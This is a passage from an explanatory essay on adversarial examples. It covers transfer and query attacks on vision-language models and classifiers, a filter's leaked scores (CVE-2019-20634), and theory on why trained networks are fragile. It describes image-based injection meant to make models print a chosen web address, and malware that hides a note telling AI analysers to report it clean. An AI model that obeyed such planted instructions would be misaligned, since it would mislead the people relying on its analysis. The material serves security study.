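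Reported success rates also depend on what counts as success. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how similar each reply was to the target caption, and counted any rating above 0.3 as a success. In one example they present as a good result, the caption described a red fire hydrant with vehicles behind it, and the reply described industrial valves and yellow hydrants by a fence. The attack clearly had an effect, but the reply didn't match the caption.

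The size of the test is also a little uncertain. The paper reports a test on 200 photographs, but all 28 success rates in its main comparison are even percentages. That would be a strange coincidence with 200 photographs, whereas a test on 50 could produce only even percentages. If there were 50, then removing the conflicting part of the gradient, which raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 92% to 96%, made the attack succeed on two more photographs.

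Newer models remain vulnerable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method covers parts of a picture and asks a model to describe the rest, which shows which regions the description depends on. It then concentrates the changes in those regions. They report success rates of up to 93% when they queried only an open model, and up to 97% when they queried the victim itself. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.4, found that plain transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, because the commercial models differ more from the substitutes. Its remedy was to use several substitutes at once and vary the picture randomly during the search.

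### When the model is disturbed but does not obey

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, had far less success with their attack because their goal was more specific. They wanted the model's reply to contain a phrase such as "visit www.example.com", whatever the user asked about the picture. They first optimised an abstract image to make two to four small open models produce the phrase. A ready-made network then turned that image into faint noise, which they added to ordinary photographs and screenshots with the same budget of 16 levels.

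Among 6,615 pairs of replies, one to the clean picture and one to the altered picture, the reply changed noticeably in 66.4%. Only 50 pairs (0.756%) showed any trace of the intended content, and only two contained the phrase itself. Most of the partial successes were on screenshots or scanned documents. With a scanned bill, for example, a phrase about card numbers led one model to invent an account number and bank details.

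| Study | Victim | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | MetaMind digit classifier | Any wrong digit | 84.24% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reply rated above 0.3 for similarity to the caption | 96% |
| Liu and Lao | Four open models | Reply differs from the one to the clean picture | 66.4% |
| Liu and Lao | Four open models | Any trace of the intended content | 0.756% |
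| Liu and Lao | Four open models | The exact phrase | 0.030% |

The low rates in the last two rows are weak evidence against transfer, because Liu and Lao attacked the same models they used as substitutes. They attribute the low rates mainly to the network that produces the noise, which tends to keep the general theme of a phrase but lose its wording. Their only real test of transfer was one picture uploaded to GPT-4o. The model detected the distortion, read the original text correctly and did not print the web address, but they kept no transcript.

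One of the four models, BLIP-2, gave the same answer to the clean and altered pictures in all 2,205 of its pairs. Liu and Lao suggest that its design may make it naturally resistant, because it compresses each picture into 32 tokens before passing it to the language model. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues report an 82% success rate on BLIP-2 with the same budget.

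The relevant row of the table depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to get a banned photograph past a filter needs only a wrong answer, while one who wants an assistant to send its user to a particular website needs it to output the exact address.

### Working from the victim's answers

A query attack tests altered inputs on the victim model itself, so it does not rely on the victim resembling another model. The number of queries it needs depends heavily on how much information each answer contains.

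Suppose the mail filter from the first section returns its score along with the label. An attacker can then work out every parameter with three queries. The spam message, which contains "prize" twice, scores 2.5. Adding one "meeting" lowers the score to 1.5, so the weight of "meeting" is −1. Adding a third "prize" to the original message instead raises the score to 4, so the weight of "prize" is 1.5. The constant must then be 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −0.5.

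A neural network has too many parameters to recover this way, but the attacker can estimate the slope of the loss for each feature of the input:

slope for feature i ≈ ( L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x − h eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change of one unit to feature i alone, h is a small number, and L is the loss for the label the attacker wants, calculated from the scores the model returns. This estimate, called a finite difference, takes two queries per feature, or 1,568 for a 28 by 28 image of a digit. The attacker needs a new estimate at every step, so an attack of 40 steps would take 62,720 queries. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, a single step would take more than half a million.

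Attackers can use fewer queries by changing all the features at once in a random direction. They measure the slope along that direction, multiply the direction by the slope, and average the results over many directions to estimate the gradient. At two queries per direction, a step with 50 directions takes 100 queries, no matter how many pixels the image has. The estimate is noisy, but each step only has to move the input in roughly the right direction.

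If the model returns only a label, a tiny change usually leaves the answer the same and the attacker learns almost nothing. They have to work near the decision boundary, where small changes do alter the label. To make a photograph of a dog count as "cat", the attacker can

1. start with a real photograph of a cat, which already gets the right label for the attacker's purpose;
2. blend it with the dog photograph, and use repeated halving to find the blend where the label changes;
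3. take a small random step sideways, roughly along the boundary;
4. take a small step towards the dog photograph, keeping the new image only if the label is still "cat";
5. repeat steps 3 and 4 until the image looks enough like the dog.

This attack starts from an input that already gets the wrong label and works back towards the original input, the reverse of most full-access attacks.

Recovering the linear dog classifier from the previous section takes about ten times as many queries with only labels as with scores. With scores, 10,001 queries are enough to recover its 10,000 weights and its constant exactly. With only labels, the attacker has to find how far each pixel must change to flip the label. Each query halves the remaining range, so finding that point to within a thousandth takes about ten queries per pixel, or roughly 100,000 in all. A neural network is harder still, because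 its boundary bends and the attacker has to keep remeasuring it.

Hiding the scores therefore slows this kind of attack but doesn't prevent it. It does even less against a substitute attack like the one Papernot and colleagues used on MetaMind, which needed only labels. Limiting the number of queries can help against both, though an attacker who uses a public model may not need to query the target at all.

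*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a successful query attack on Google Cloud Vision, an image recognition service that Google trained on its own data. The service was a more realistic target than the Amazon and Google classifiers in the 2016 experiments, which the researchers had trained through their own accounts.

### A mail filter that published its scores

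In 2019, security researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email protection product put its scores in the headers of emails, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. They used these scores to train a copy of the classifier. By studying the copy, they learned what kinds of content earned a favourable score, which would help an attacker write malicious emails that get delivered. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634.

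The researchers combined a query attack with a substitute model. The scores gave them much more information about each email than a "spam" or "legitimate" label would have, which made the substitute easier to train. They could then test as many emails on it as they liked without Proofpoint seeing them.

### Do attackers need to keep their changes small?

Most of the experiments so far assume that the attacker starts with a given input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real situations where an attacker would be bound by such a rule. They sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to use:

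- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker must alter a given input so subtly that nobody can tell it from the original.
- **Same content.** Somebody illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
- **Nothing suspicious.** A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards would take for an ordinary face.
- **Required payload.** A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that does the damage.
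- **No restriction.** A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold anything at all in front of its face recognition camera.

They found convincing examples of every kind except the first. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to detect, but they can use an obvious one if the subtle one fails.

Many papers justify studying small changes to inputs by the danger that a self-driving car could misread an altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A safe car has to handle missing signs anyway, because wind can also blow them down.

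The usual distance measures don't match what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes most of the pixel values and so counts as a large perturbation. Other changes of the same measured size are obvious.

This criticism is strong against papers that claim to make products secure by defending against small changes, because a classifier that withstands small changes could still be easy to fool with a bag or a border. It is weaker against the attacks themselves. An attacker who may change anything can also make a small change, so a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against less restricted attackers.

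A user might unknowingly upload an attacker's picture to a vision-language model. The user normally has no original to compare it with, so the picture only has to look unsuspicious. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which, at a budget of 16 levels, people judged about 32% of the altered pictures to be perturbed. The model o3 sometimes zoomed in on an area it identified as odd and still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

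### What real attackers have done

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which it passed to human experts.

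Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small part of the remainder and found tricks that scammers had known for decades. The team released screenshots of 100 evasive pages with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. These pages are good evidence that simple tricks can trouble a modern classifier, but weaker evidence of how common sophisticated attacks are, because the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A skilled attacker would aim for a page that the detector confidently labels as legitimate, and the sample would not include such a page.

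In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so counting queries alone would miss the time people spent. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

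Real systems also make query attacks harder than most experiments do. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not know which part of the system caught a message, or when.

The paper's findings don't fully support its title. When its authors presented the work, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The lack of recorded incidents is not very reassuring either, because a successful adversarial example can look just like an ordinary mistake by the classifier. Unless somebody recovers their tools, there may be no sign that the attacker computed gradients.

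*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade such a detector. It argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are a more practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers might try random changes and keep whichever works best. This procedure is much like a gradient attack, except that the attacker guesses which changes to try instead of using gradients to choose them.

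In June 2025, the security company Check Point described malware whose author had hidden a message in the code. The message instructed any AI model analysing the code to report that it had found no malware. The models that Check Point tried did not follow this instruction.

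## Is gradient descent the cause?

CERT/CC writes that the vulnerability "results from using gradient descent to determine classification of inputs". Taken literally this is a slip, because gradient descent sets a network's parameters and the finished network then classifies inputs without it. As a statement about causes, it runs together three claims that could each be true or false on their own:

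- Training by gradient descent produces fragile models, whose labels change after a small change to the input.
- Gradients make a fragile model easy to attack.
- Only models trained by gradient descent are fragile.

Models trained in other ways are fragile too, so gradient descent can't be the only cause. Researchers have proved that in some simple settings it produces fragile models even though more robust ones exist. Gradients also make attacks much easier, though attackers can manage without them.

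### Where training misses a sturdier network

The training method is to blame for a network's fragility only if a more robust network could do the same job, since otherwise every method would fail. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, in a simple setting, a more robust network exists and training does not reach it. The networks in the paper have one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU). The network adds or subtracts the neurons' outputs, and the sign of the total gives the label.

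Here is their own illustration with numbers filled in. There are 10,000 features and 10,000 training examples. Each example has the value 100 in one feature of its own and zero everywhere else. Half of the examples are positive and half are negative. Two networks, each with one neuron per example, both score every positive example at +1 and every negative example at −1:

- In the sturdy network, each neuron multiplies its example's feature by 0.02 and subtracts 1, so it outputs nothing until that feature passes 50.
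- In the fragile network, each neuron multiplies its example's feature by 0.01 and subtracts nothing, so any positive value switches it on.

An attacker takes a positive example and adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 features that belong to negative examples. In the fragile network, 5,000 neurons each output 0.0004, lowering the score by 2, from +1 to −1. The change has a Euclidean length of 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.8, while the example has length 100. In the sturdy network, the same change does not affect the score because none of those neurons reaches its threshold. Flipping a label there takes a change of length at least 50.

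Training tends towards the fragile kind of network because its parameters are smaller. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe where training ends up with the logistic or exponential loss. Once the network labels every training example correctly, the parameters keep growing, but their relative sizes settle towards a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

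where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. In words, the network ends up with small parameters for the scores it produces. Strictly, the theorems only guarantee a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the minimum itself. Vardi and colleagues proved that under their assumptions every such point is fragile. For a linear classifier, small weights put the boundary as far as possible from the examples, so this result is a little surprising. With a hidden layer, small parameters and distant boundaries are different goals. Researchers call the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution, among many that fit the data, its implicit bias.

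The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the d features of each input form a vector of length √d, and that these vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. It limits the number of examples, m, as well: with 10,000 features, the theorem covers at most 3,333 examples, and fewer if they overlap. If each label has a fair share of the examples, one direction is enough to attack all of them:

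z = η × Σ yᵢ xᵢ

Subtracting z from any positive training example, or adding it to any negative one, flips the predicted label. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m), while a robust network would withstand changes of length proportional to √d. The direction of z depends only on the training data, so an attacker who has the data could compute it without seeing the model and use it against every network of this type trained on the same data.

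Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs where the proof doesn't apply. Vardi and his co-authors trained networks on random data with 100 to 1,000 features, using far more examples than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the lowest one, and a single small change flipped all of those. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

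*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends these results from training examples to new ones. Its data form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, and the training set can be much larger than before. The trained network labels new examples correctly with high probability, yet a change proportional to √(d/k) flips its labels. A network with one neuron per cluster would label the examples just as well and withstand a change of √d/8. Near any example, that network responds to only one cluster's direction, while the trained network responds to all k, so small pushes along each of them add up.

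Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, both label new examples correctly, but flipping the nearest-neighbour label takes a change proportional to √d. The comparison is useful, but it varies the kind of model as well as the training method. The gap also depends on the number of clusters, and the theorem gives little reason to expect a gap when there are only a few. Neither proof covers the deep networks that most of the attacks above targeted.

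### When the same tendency helps

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worked out what the neurons learn in a similar setting when the network is trained by ordinary gradient descent with finite steps. Each neuron's weights come close to an average of all the cluster centres that share a label. If cats and dogs are both labelled "animal", for example, no neuron learns to detect cats alone.

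Li and colleagues then trained the network on finer labels, which named the cluster each example came from, and merged these into the original two labels after training. This time each neuron learned a single cluster, and the network withstood changes proportional to √d, the best possible. The finer labels didn't guarantee this, since they also constructed a fragile network that fits those labels almost perfectly. Training reached the robust network because of the same implicit bias of gradient descent that had made the network fragile with coarse labels.

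The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two. Networks trained on all ten labels withstood projected gradient descent attacks better than networks trained on the merged labels, and the same happened with handwritten digits grouped into odd and even. The proof requires the number of features to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that suggests about ten billion features, while the artificial data in the experiments had 3,072. The researchers say that their assumptions may be stricter than necessary, and the experiments support that.

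Changing the neurons can have a similar effect. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) multiplied the ReLU's output by cosᵖ⁻¹(x, w), where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With p = 3, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.1 produces only a hundredth of the usual output, so a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. For classifiers built by hand and cluster centres of length 1, they proved that the averaging classifier fails at changes of about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters (0.1 for 100 clusters), while a classifier with separate neurons for each cluster withstands changes of up to about 0.71. They conjecture that training reaches the sturdier classifier, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments.

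The loss matters as well. Adversarial training also uses gradient descent, but it lowers the loss on altered inputs and produces more robust models. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that, in adversarial training of logistic regression, gradient descent tends towards the direction that keeps the two classes furthest apart after the worst allowed change. An earlier proof of this tendency required step sizes that shrink exponentially as √d grows.

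In the settings where researchers have proved that training causes fragility, gradient descent acts together with ReLU neurons, coarse labels and an ordinary loss. Changing the labels or the loss while still using gradient descent can produce a much more robust model, and changing the neurons probably can too.

### Fragile models that gradient descent did not train

Small changes to the input can fool a network even before it is trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with random weights. For an input with d features and length √d, such a network typically gives a score of magnitude about 1, and the gradient of the score also has length about 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so one step against it, of a length that doesn't grow with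 d, is enough to change the sign of the score. With 10,000 features, the input has length 100, and the step is on the order of 1% of that length.

The theorem holds with high probability unless the hidden layer is exponentially wide. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other kinds of neuron.

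Vardi's and Frei's groups both object that these theorems can't explain why trained networks are fragile, because trained networks are not random. The objection is fair, since a random network has not learned to classify anything correctly and the theorems only show that its output is easy to flip. But gradient descent usually starts from random weights, so training may fail to remove an existing fragility rather than create a new one.

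Attacks on models that were not trained by gradient descent provide more direct evidence. Dalvi and colleagues attacked such a spam filter in 2004, and Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow fooled such a decision tree with examples made for a logistic regression. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, infer from this kind of transfer that high sensitivity is universal and does not depend on the learning method. This goes a little too far, because the nearest-neighbour comparison shows that methods can differ greatly in how much change they withstand. Still, the attacks show that gradient-trained models are not the only fragile ones.

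Support vector machines show how the gradient used in an attack differs from gradient descent in training. Programs usually train them by solving a quadratic optimisation problem with other methods, but many of the finished models still have gradients that an attacker can follow. The version studied by Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, computes its score as

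f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Each training example xᵢ adds to the score of nearby inputs, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. At a distance of 0.1, the exponential term is 0.37 if γ is 100, but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ if γ is 10,000. In a small demonstration, both settings gave 100% accuracy on test data. The gradient attack moved two inputs to the boundary when γ was 100, but when γ was 10,000 the same inputs either moved away from it or needed many more steps to reach it. On handwritten digits and spam, a small decrease in γ could sharply raise the attack's success rate.

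Han and Rubinstein present a high γ as a defence that does not reduce accuracy. This seems optimistic, because gradients are a very good tool for finding a weakness, but making them useless does not remove it. A flat score gives the attacker no direction to follow, but the boundary may be as close to the inputs as before. With more than two classes, their own alternative attack, which follows the gradient of the ratio between two classes' scores, worked better than the standard one. An attacker can also use a substitute model or query the victim model.

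### Rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed local linearity: near a given input, a network behaves much like the dog classifier, and thousands of tiny pushes add up. The theorem on random networks supports this, as does the ease with which one-step attacks cause some wrong label. Their failure to produce a chosen label, when many-step attacks succeed, suggests that trained networks also curve in ways that matter. Linearity can't be the whole explanation in any case. Both networks in the 10,000-feature example are linear close to a training example, apart from the kinks where neurons switch on, yet one is far sturdier. For a linear score, the distance to the boundary is

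|score| / length of the gradient

so a linear classifier is fragile only if its score is steep compared with its size.

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the cause is in the data. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that an attacker can easily change. For example, the word "meeting" is more common in legitimate mail, so the mail filter gains accuracy by using it, but a spammer can easily add it. In photographs, such patterns may be too faint for people to notice.

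"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers slightly altered training photographs so that a trained network gave each one a chosen wrong label. They then recorded that label as the correct one, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their proper labels. It did far better than chance, which suggests that the alterations contained patterns useful for classifying real photographs and were not just quirks of the original network.

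The experiment is strong evidence that some adversarial changes contain real predictive patterns, though it can't show that all of them do. These patterns also help explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones. If this explanation is right, gradient descent is not the main cause, because any method that seeks only accuracy could learn to rely on these patterns. The proofs about clusters are a partial counterexample, since in those settings a network can be both accurate and robust, but training still fails to find one.

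A third explanation is geometric. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 100 in 10,000 dimensions, and a classifier divides the sphere in half with a flat cut through the centre. Two random inputs are typically about 141 apart, but a random input is only about 1 from the cut, because that distance depends on a single coordinate. Any other division into equal halves leaves at least as many inputs within a given distance of the other half. Min and Vidal cite three papers from 2018 and 2019 showing that no robust classifier exists for some data distributions, whatever the training method.

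Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. Photographs presumably are concentrated in this way, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. People also easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that a robust classifier for them is possible. Geometry therefore explains why a classifier's boundary can easily end up close to the data, but it probably doesn't require the boundary to be there.

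Finally, the network may be too small. The Lipschitz constant of a score is the most the score can change per unit of change in the input. If an input scores 2 and the constant is 0.5, no change to the input smaller than 4 can flip the label. According to Frei and colleagues' summary of a 2021 result by Bubeck and Sellke, a network with too few parameters cannot both fit its training data exactly and keep this constant small. A large network may therefore be necessary for robustness, but it isn't sufficient. Frei's theorem applies to networks of any width, and widening the networks in Vardi's experiments did not help.

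### Overlapping features

Papers from 2025 and 2026 look for the cause inside the network. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions to store them in, so it gives them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. For example, a network can store three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. Reading off A then gives

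reading of A = A − ½B − ½C

If A is 1 and the others are 0, the reading is 1. An attacker who raises B and C to 1 lowers the reading to 0 without changing A. With many features, each one needs to change only slightly. If 1,000 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, changing each by 0.02 in the right direction shifts the reading of "dog" by 1. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear dog classifier, with hidden features in place of pixels.

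Gorton and Lewis suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. The ResNet18 result is weaker evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples, because adversarial training might reduce both superposition and fragility without one causing the other.

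*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen the fragile features in advance, the network dropped exactly those. The superposition account and the one by Ilyas and colleagues may therefore describe the same change in the network.

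*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests the mechanism most directly. In artificial settings, gradient attacks found changes that pointed in nearly the same direction as the best changes predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity above 0.92. As different models arranged their features more similarly, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary. That seems right, since the linear dog classifier has no hidden features to overlap and is still easy to fool.

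### Does the note's formal claim hold?

The formal claim in VU#425163 has a problem of its own. It promises an x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary ε" and has an arbitrarily different label. If this means every ε above zero, however small, the claim is false. Let y be the label that the network gives to x, let Zᵢ be its logit for label i, and define the lead of y as

M(x) = Z_y(x) − max{ Zᵢ(x) : i ≠ y }

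M(x) is positive unless x lies exactly on the decision boundary. Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so M is continuous too, and if it is positive at x, it stays positive within some distance r of x. An attacker limited to changes smaller than r therefore cannot alter the label.

The dog classifier shows how large r can be. Its photograph scores −2, and changing every pixel by δ raises the score by at most 10,000 × 0.02 × δ = 200δ, so no attack with a budget below 0.01 can succeed. Even the averaging classifier that Min and Vidal describe as fragile withstands nearly every change slightly shorter than 1/√K. Digital images also limit attacks, because each pixel is stored as a whole number of grey levels and a budget smaller than one level allows no change.

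The claim that an attacker can force an arbitrary label is also too strong. Training does not guarantee that every label has the highest logit for at least one input, and without such an input, the network can never output that label.

If "some arbitrary ε" means only that a suitable ε exists, the claim is almost trivial. Replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat changes the label, and some ε is larger than the difference between the two, so even a perfect classifier would meet this definition. This is partly because the formal claim does not require y to remain the correct label for x′.

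CERT/CC probably had in mind an ε small enough for a person to miss the change or not to mind it. A claim that the evidence supports would apply to a particular network, distance measure, budget ε and target label t:

P( some x′ within ε of x gets the label t ) is close to 1

where x is drawn from ordinary inputs that the network labels correctly and that do not belong to t. Experiments can check this, and Carlini and Wagner's attack met the standard even with the least likely label as its target. For many image classifiers with ordinary training, the probability is evidently close to 1 at budgets that people would barely notice. Adversarial training can lower it, and within a certified radius the wrong label is ruled out, at least with stated confidence.

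This version does not mention gradient descent. Naming the algorithm is still a convenient way to identify products that may have the flaw, since neural networks are usually trained with it. But the note would not cover a vendor who replaced a neural network with a decision tree, even though the new classifier could still be easy to fool.

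## What do confidentiality, integrity and availability mean for a machine learning component?

Reading a stored file without permission breaches its confidentiality, editing it without permission breaches its integrity, and deleting it without permission breaches its availability. A trained classifier is also a file, so an attacker can steal, edit or delete it. In a misclassification attack, the attacker gets the model to label an input wrongly without doing any of these things. The model is built to accept inputs, often from strangers. Researchers mostly call this attack a breach of integrity, but they define integrity in several ways, some of which don't cover it.

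### Six schemes, three words

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of a network intrusion detector, which labels each event on a computer network as normal or as an intrusion. In an integrity attack, the detector labels an intrusion as normal. In an availability attack, it mislabels so many events, both normal ones and intrusions, that the system becomes effectively unusable, and its administrators may switch it off. The paper has no separate category for confidentiality attacks, although it mentions attacks that make a learning system reveal its internal state.

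Four years later, the same group revised the scheme in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), tying each term to one kind of error. Integrity attacks work through false negatives (hostile inputs that the classifier accepts), and availability attacks usually work through false positives (harmless inputs that it rejects). The paper defined the integrity goal as stopping attackers from reaching the system's assets. This makes "integrity" very broad, since it covers an intruder who gets past the detector and only copies some files, which most security specialists would call a loss of confidentiality.

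The revised scheme also needs one hostile label and one harmless label, and its authors acknowledge that extending it to more labels isn't straightforward. It isn't obvious how the scheme would apply when a classifier labels a turtle as a rifle.

Later schemes are less tied to detectors. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey for security researchers, defines integrity attacks as those that induce outputs or behaviours of the attacker's choosing. Biggio and Roli classify an attack as one on availability if the errors disrupt normal operation, and as one on integrity if they don't. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, defines all three terms by what authorised people can do. Vassilev and colleagues define them by the attacker's goal.

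The table shows what counts as a breach under each scheme, and where each puts misclassification attacks.

| Scheme | Confidentiality or privacy | Integrity | Availability | Misclassification attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | No heading | Hostile inputs pass as normal | Errors make the system unusable | Integrity or availability |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | No heading | Attackers reach the system's assets | Attackers interfere with normal operation | Integrity or availability |
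| Papernot and colleagues | Attackers extract the model or its training data | Attackers induce outputs they have chosen | Attackers prevent access to meaningful outputs or to the system's features | Mainly integrity |
| Biggio and Roli | Attackers obtain private information about the system, its users or its data | Errors leave normal operation intact | Errors disrupt normal operation for legitimate users | Integrity |
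| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Unauthorised people gain access to the data, algorithm or model | Unauthorised people modify the system | Authorised people lose access to the system | Integrity |
| Vassilev and colleagues | The system leaks restricted or proprietary information | Attackers make the system misperform and give predictions that suit them | Attackers disrupt other users' timely and reliable access | Integrity |

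Even schemes that agree can appear to contradict each other. Papernot and his co-authors say that causing false positives in a face recognition system harms the integrity of authentication, while the 2010 scheme links false positives to availability. But a false positive in face recognition means accepting an impostor, whereas in an intrusion detector it means rejecting harmless traffic. Accepting an impostor would count as a breach of integrity under both schemes.

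The term used for the first column varies between sources. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" because researchers have tended to apply it both to stealing a model's parameters and to exposing its training data. Papernot and colleagues keep confidentiality and add privacy as a fourth property. Copying a bank's fraud detector may reveal nothing about its customers, whereas finding out that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data reveals something about a person. Both kinds of information come from the model, and these definitions barely cover secrets held elsewhere in the system, such as documents in an office whose face recognition lock admits the wrong person.

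### Integrity when nobody has modified the model

Siva Kumar and colleagues list 11 kinds of deliberate attack. For each, they record which of confidentiality, integrity and availability it compromises, and whether the attacker violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. They record that "perturbation attacks", in which the attacker stealthily modifies an input to get a desired response, compromise integrity. They also record that these attacks violate no access rule, because the attacker needs no special privileges and submits the input as a legitimate user would.

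These two entries don't fit their definition of integrity, under which only authorised people can modify the system. A misclassification attack doesn't modify the system. Suppose a mail service records a cryptographic hash of its spam filter, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint will be the same before and after a spammer adds "meeting" three times to an advertisement. The spammer has altered only their own message, which they are authorised to do.

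In some attacks, the attacker alters somebody else's data. In one of the catalogue's examples, the attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a classifier labels a normal scan abnormal. An outsider who changed the image in a hospital's records would have breached the integrity of those records. But the attack on the classifier doesn't require such a breach, since a dishonest person with permission to edit the image could cause the same error.

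To cover both cases, integrity has to include the model's outputs. A classifier can have, or lose, three kinds of integrity:

- **Parameter integrity:** the parameters in use are the ones that the owner approved.
- **Input integrity:** the input that reaches the model is the one that the sender or sensor supplied.
- **Output integrity:** people who supply or influence inputs cannot make the model give labels that conflict with its purpose.

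Output integrity means that an attacker can't make a model's errors far more frequent or choose which errors occur. It doesn't require every label to be correct. A filter that mislabels one message in a hundred without any interference is inaccurate, but nobody has attacked it.

Of the six definitions, the one by Vassilev and colleagues comes closest to this. It requires deliberate interference, a system that performs badly against its intended objectives, and predictions that suit the attacker. The definition by Papernot and colleagues is nearly as good but a little too wide, because taken literally it covers anyone who submits a photograph of a cat to get the label "cat".

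Papernot and colleagues add that an attacker may only need to lower the model's confidence. Suppose the mail service moves a message to the junk folder only if its spam probability is above 0.9. The original advertisement for a prize has a probability of 0.92. Adding "meeting" once lowers this to 0.82. The model still labels the message as spam, but the service delivers it to the inbox. Output integrity should therefore cover every model output that the rest of the system uses, including confidence scores.

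This can be a security flaw even if nobody has broken an access rule. Spring and colleagues use CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". For example, users of a mail service would expect that advertisers can't choose which folder their messages go to, even if the service never wrote that down. But an implicit policy can be hard to define precisely, and two people may disagree about whether a particular label violates it.

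### A genuine message goes missing

The schemes differ most clearly when the filter rejects mail it should deliver. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues gave rejecting valid email as an example of how an attacker might degrade a learning system. The small mail filter from the first section can make this error even if no one has tampered with its training.

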